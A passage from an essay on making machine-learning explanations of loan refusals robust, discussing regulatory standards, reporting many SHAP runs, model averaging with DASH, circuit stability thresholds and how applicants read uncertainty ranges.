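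Someone other than the lender could pick the setting. Hinns and colleagues call for shared standards in high-stakes sectors such as banking. These would cover the ranking rule, the permitted changes, the types of model, the counterfactual method and the form of the report. A lender bound by such a standard would have few alternatives left to try in private. Auditors could check every bank with one program, and an applicant refused by two banks could compare their letters.

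The existing US rules for refusal notices are looser because they let the lender choose the comparison group. A standard that specified one group would remove that choice at almost no cost to lenders.

A tight standard can also impose a bad method on every bank. For example, SHAP's usual rule for absent features can hide indirect discrimination, and if a regulator required that rule, every bank's explanations would have the same weakness. Banks would also lobby over the standard, and a setting that favours lenders would do more damage in a national standard than in one bank's software. Better methods would take longer to reach applicants too, because a bank couldn't adopt one until the regulator had revised the standard.

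Still, a flaw in a public standard is easier to find and correct than one in a private procedure. Researchers can study the standard without access to any bank, and the regulator can correct every bank's explanations with a single amendment. If each version were dated and applied only to later applications, nobody could use an amendment to change the rules for a case already decided. A bank that believed the required method misled its customers could send a second explanation alongside the first and say why.

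The case for standards is also much stronger for some choices than for others. No lender has a legitimate reason to prefer one seed to another, or to settle ties differently from one applicant to the next. A regulator could therefore immediately fix the seed rule, the tie-breaks, the unit of the budget and the treatment of failed runs. The reference group, the rule for absent features and the permitted changes depend on what question the explanation should answer. A regulator would have to decide that first, preferably after hearing from refused applicants as well as banks.

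## Reporting many runs instead of one

A lender that fixes its procedure in advance can't pick the explanation it likes best. But the applicant still receives only one of the many explanations that reasonable choices could have produced, and hers may be unusual. A second safeguard is to report the results of many runs together. The applicant can then see how rare a favourable run is, so the lender gains little from it.

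Social scientists call this approach multiverse analysis. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe four steps: list the decisions that could have gone differently, find legitimate alternatives for each, discard the combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis for the rest. If too many combinations remain, researchers can run a random sample of them. The provider of an explanation would report how often each feature appears among the main reasons, its range of ranks, and how well the runs agree.

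### Ten runs for one refusal

Suppose a lender runs SHAP ten times for one rejected applicant, drawing new background rows each time. The table gives hypothetical ranks for four features.

| Feature | Rank in runs 1 to 10 | Range of ranks | Runs in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1–2 | 10 |
| Savings | 2, 3, 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 1, 2 | 1–4 | 7 |
| Gender | 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3 | 2–4 | 3 |
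| Time in job | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 4 | 3–4 | 0 |

The ten runs form 45 pairs, and in 24 of them both runs have the same top two features. A lender that reported a single run could choose run 4, in which gender comes last. A lender that reported all ten would have to write something like this:

> We calculated the reasons for our decision ten times, comparing you with a different sample of applicants each time. Your income was one of the two main reasons every time, your savings seven times and your gender three times.

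Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often gender matters. Three runs out of ten is compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%. More runs narrow the range. If a feature is missing from all 59 of 59 random runs, the applicant can be 95% confident that it would appear in fewer than 5% of runs.

The lender could still repeat the whole set until it got one it liked. If gender makes the top two in 30% of runs, a lender that reports one run needs three attempts for a 95% chance of getting one without gender. All ten runs in a set leave gender out with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so the lender would need 105 sets for the same 95% chance. At ten seconds per run, that takes about three hours, which is practical for a single applicant. With sets of 50, the chance that a set leaves gender out falls to about 1 in 56 million.

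Hwang and colleagues give an example of such a report for the German credit applicant whose top three reasons changed completely between runs. Over five runs, savings, checking account, credit amount and credit history were each in the top three in three runs, loan duration in two and existing credits in one. They suggest treating a feature as part of a stable core if it is in the top three in at least four of the five runs. This applicant has no stable core, so a lender writing an honest letter would have to admit that no reason stood out reliably.

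Hwang and colleagues also compare the disagreement with sets of simulated rankings from their random baseline. Only 0.2% of the simulated sets disagreed as much as this applicant's five rankings, compared with 68% for the median applicant. The score depends on the simulation's settings, and they stress that it isn't the probability that an explanation is correct.

For LIME, BayesLIME from *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) takes less computation than repeated runs, since it estimates an explanation's uncertainty from a single run. But that run uses only one set of settings, so it can't show what other settings would have given.

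### Averaging over many models

When the variation comes from retraining, a provider can average it out. Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which trains many models independently, computes SHAP values for each and averages them. The lender still makes decisions with its original model.

If two features have similar averages, DASH reports a tie. Caraker and colleagues' test divides the average difference between the two features by its standard error, and treats the order as unreliable if the result is below 1.96. Suppose income leads the debt ratio by 0.01 on average across 25 models, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is 0.05/√25, or 0.01, so the result is 1 and the features tie. The refusal notice would then list them as "jointly the primary risk factors". With 100 models and the same average and spread, the result would be 2 and income would come first. A lender could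 therefore create or avoid a tie by choosing the number of models, so it should fix that number in advance.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 models. In one experiment with artificial data, averaging over 25 brought disagreement about the order of correlated features below 1%. In another, it reduced disagreement to 3–4%, compared with 16–19% for single models. Real data can require many more models. For the two most unstable features in the breast cancer data, single models disagreed about the order 44.8% of the time, and averages of 25 models still disagreed 29.8% of the time. Averages of 50 never disagreed, but probably only because there were just 50 models in total, so every average used the same ones. By Caraker and colleagues' formula, this pair needs about 120 models to cut the chance of a wrong order to 5%.

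Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe a longer version of the method in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. It trains 200 models with random settings, discards those that predict poorly, and averages up to 30 that rely on different features. On the breast cancer data, this raised the stability of the ranking from 0.376 to 0.925, where 1 means the same ranking every time. Averaging over models that had different seeds reached 0.862, so most of the gain came from averaging rather than selection. Using the extra computation to train one very large model didn't help, and on artificial data its rankings were less stable than an ordinary model's.

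A more basic problem with using DASH to explain a refusal is that the applicant wants to know why one particular model refused her. If that model uses only her declared income, an average over 25 models might give half the credit to her bank deposits, which did not affect the decision. US law requires the actual principal reasons, so a DASH average seems a poor basis for a refusal notice, even though Caraker and colleagues recommend it for this use. It is better suited to claims about which features generally predict default. For users who need to understand the deployed model, Caraker and colleagues advise reporting that model's own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

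### A threshold for circuits

For circuits in language models, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled data sets and reporting the average overlap between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average is above 0.8, and adding a caveat otherwise. This threshold is fairly strict, because two circuits of 20 connections each have an overlap of 0.82 if they share 18 connections (18 of 22 distinct connections) but only 0.74 if they share 17.

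An average above 0.8 can still hide a minority result. If 90 of 100 runs give one circuit and the other ten all give a second circuit with no connections in common, the average overlap is 0.82. The developer could call the first circuit stable without mentioning the second. A split like this is plausible because Méloux and colleagues found that the overlaps for GPT-2 Small sometimes clustered around more than one value. Publishing how often each connection appeared would reveal the minority. Méloux and colleagues also ask researchers to test other settings, because resampling the examples doesn't show how the choice of estimator affects the result.

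### Multiverse analysis of whole pipelines

A multiverse analysis can vary choices throughout a pipeline. Researchers often plot the results as a specification curve, which orders the estimates from smallest to largest, with the choices that produced each one marked below it.

Linde and colleagues used this approach to recheck a study of friendships in primary school classrooms. The original study found that children who were similarly helpful to others were more likely to be friends. Only 47 of the 324 combinations of reasonable choices gave a statistically clear result in that direction. The curve also showed that the result depended mostly on how the researchers measured similarity, which a single rerun would not have revealed.

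Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, apply the method to machine learning. Using a model that predicts whether people have public health insurance, they show how choices in its design and evaluation affect how fair it appears. They want to prevent fairness hacking, in which a developer reports whichever fairness score looks best. A bank could apply the method to its explanations by running every combination of its age codings, candidate models and reference groups, and publishing the reasons that each produces.

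Such a report should include runs that crashed. When Linde and colleagues used 144 combinations of analysis choices to recheck a study of news coverage, some of the analyses never finished, and all of the failures involved the same type of statistical model. Leaving out failed runs can therefore bias the results.

### What agreement can hide

Averages can hide opposite explanations. Suppose greater height raises the predicted risk of heart disease by 0.1 in half of a hospital's models and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half. The average is zero, which suggests height doesn't matter, although it matters in every model. Averaging the sizes without their signs gives 0.1 but hides the disagreement about direction. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, note that the average of a multiverse need not match any analysis in it, and propose measuring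 the distances between results to see whether they form one cluster or several. In the height example, it would be enough to report that height raised the risk in half of the models and lowered it in the other half.

Runs can also agree because they share a flaw. If a lender bars its counterfactual software from changing gender, ten runs will all leave gender out. If a model discriminates only through part-time work, SHAP's usual rule for absent features will give gender zero credit in every run. K-Means summaries of the background data also gave stable explanations, but these often differed from the explanations produced with the full data. Even a measured gain in accuracy may depend on the choice of target. On artificial data, *First-Mover Bias* counts an explanation as accurate if it agrees with an equal split of credit among correlated features, which is a sensible convention but not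 the only possible one.

### Choosing which runs to include

Someone who reports many runs still chooses which runs to include. In the loan example, the lender could add ten runs that compare the applicant only with other women. Gender would score exactly zero in each, so the share of runs in which it ranks in the top two would fall from three in ten to three in twenty. The lender would still be reporting every run and could defend each one.

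Because each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the number of runs, Linde and colleagues recommend testing a small set of important combinations and registering it in advance. Saraceno and Calcagnì add that every analysis in the set should estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. By that standard, the lender shouldn't pool comparisons with women and comparisons with all applicants, because the two kinds of comparison answer different questions. It could report a separate table for each.

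A very large set of runs isn't necessarily fairer. *IPMAN* (Linde, Sun and Chan, 2026) describes a dispute over a study by Ganslmeier and Vlandas that covered 3.6 billion specifications and suggested that findings in political science are not robust. Auspurg objected that many of the specifications were poorly justified, and that the results became more stable without most of them. A lender could similarly cast doubt on an unwelcome explanation by adding poorly justified runs until no reason seemed reliable.

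*IPMAN* also repeats a warning about an "illusion of probability", the mistaken belief that the most common result in a multiverse is more likely to be correct than any other. If runs differ only in their random draws and seven in ten name savings, that share estimates how often the software would name savings, not the probability that savings is the real reason. If the runs also differ in their settings, the share depends on how many runs the lender included with each setting.

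### What it costs

Each run in Hwang and colleagues' experiment took about 24 hours. At that speed, ten runs for all 9,000 borrowers would take about ten days. But only refused applicants receive refusal notices. If there were 1,000 of them, ten runs each would take just over a day.

Retraining can cost more, so Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and going up to ten or 25 only if some features remain hard to order. They estimate that this would need about 12 models on average. However, the first check can miss unstable pairs, and on the breast cancer data it found only 27% of them. They also acknowledge that deciding whether to continue after seeing the results calls for stricter statistical thresholds. For a small credit model, it may be simpler to train all 25. Cost is a more serious objection for a developer that wants to compare ten large sparse autoencoders, because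 it has to pay for ten training runs.

### Whether recipients understand ranges

Hwang and colleagues leave open how to explain this kind of variation to people who aren't experts. Studies of similar information give mixed results. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), nurses and shift planners saw forecasts with a shaded band around the predicted line. When asked which days were most uncertain, they tended to pick days when the band peaked or dipped rather than days when it was widest. Short on-screen explanations didn't solve this problem, although they could reliably tell which days needed action. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) studied uncertain explanations of wine quality scores, but the researchers made only two of five measurements uncertain because they expected more to confuse people.

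The word "uncertainty" also confuses some people. Some participants in *EUCA* (2021) needed a researcher to explain it, though others liked getting a range of house prices because it gave them options. One participant in *FINCH* (2025) mistook uncertainty about an explanation for uncertainty about the prediction, even though everyone in the study had a lot of experience with machine learning. A refused applicant could make the same mistake and conclude that the bank nearly accepted her.

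The most encouraging evidence comes from *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), in which 236 people estimated house prices with the help of a model. Participants received either counterfactuals with ranges of values, single-value counterfactuals, feature importance scores or no explanation. Only those who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than those with no explanation. However, the three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another, so the paper's claim that ranges are clearly superior goes too far. Ranges also didn't help people predict the model's output. The ranges described which houses would get a different prediction, not how much an explanation varied between runs.

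Applicants might also receive conflicting explanations. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) gave people two explanations of the same claim, one about its content and one about its social context. When they conflicted, many participants still valued having both, but a few became less sure of their decision.

None of these studies tested a letter listing how often each reason appeared. Because the nurses and planners misread shaded bands, counts in plain words seem safest for applicants. The lender could keep the full table of runs, including the settings and any failures, so that the auditor can check the letter's counts against it.
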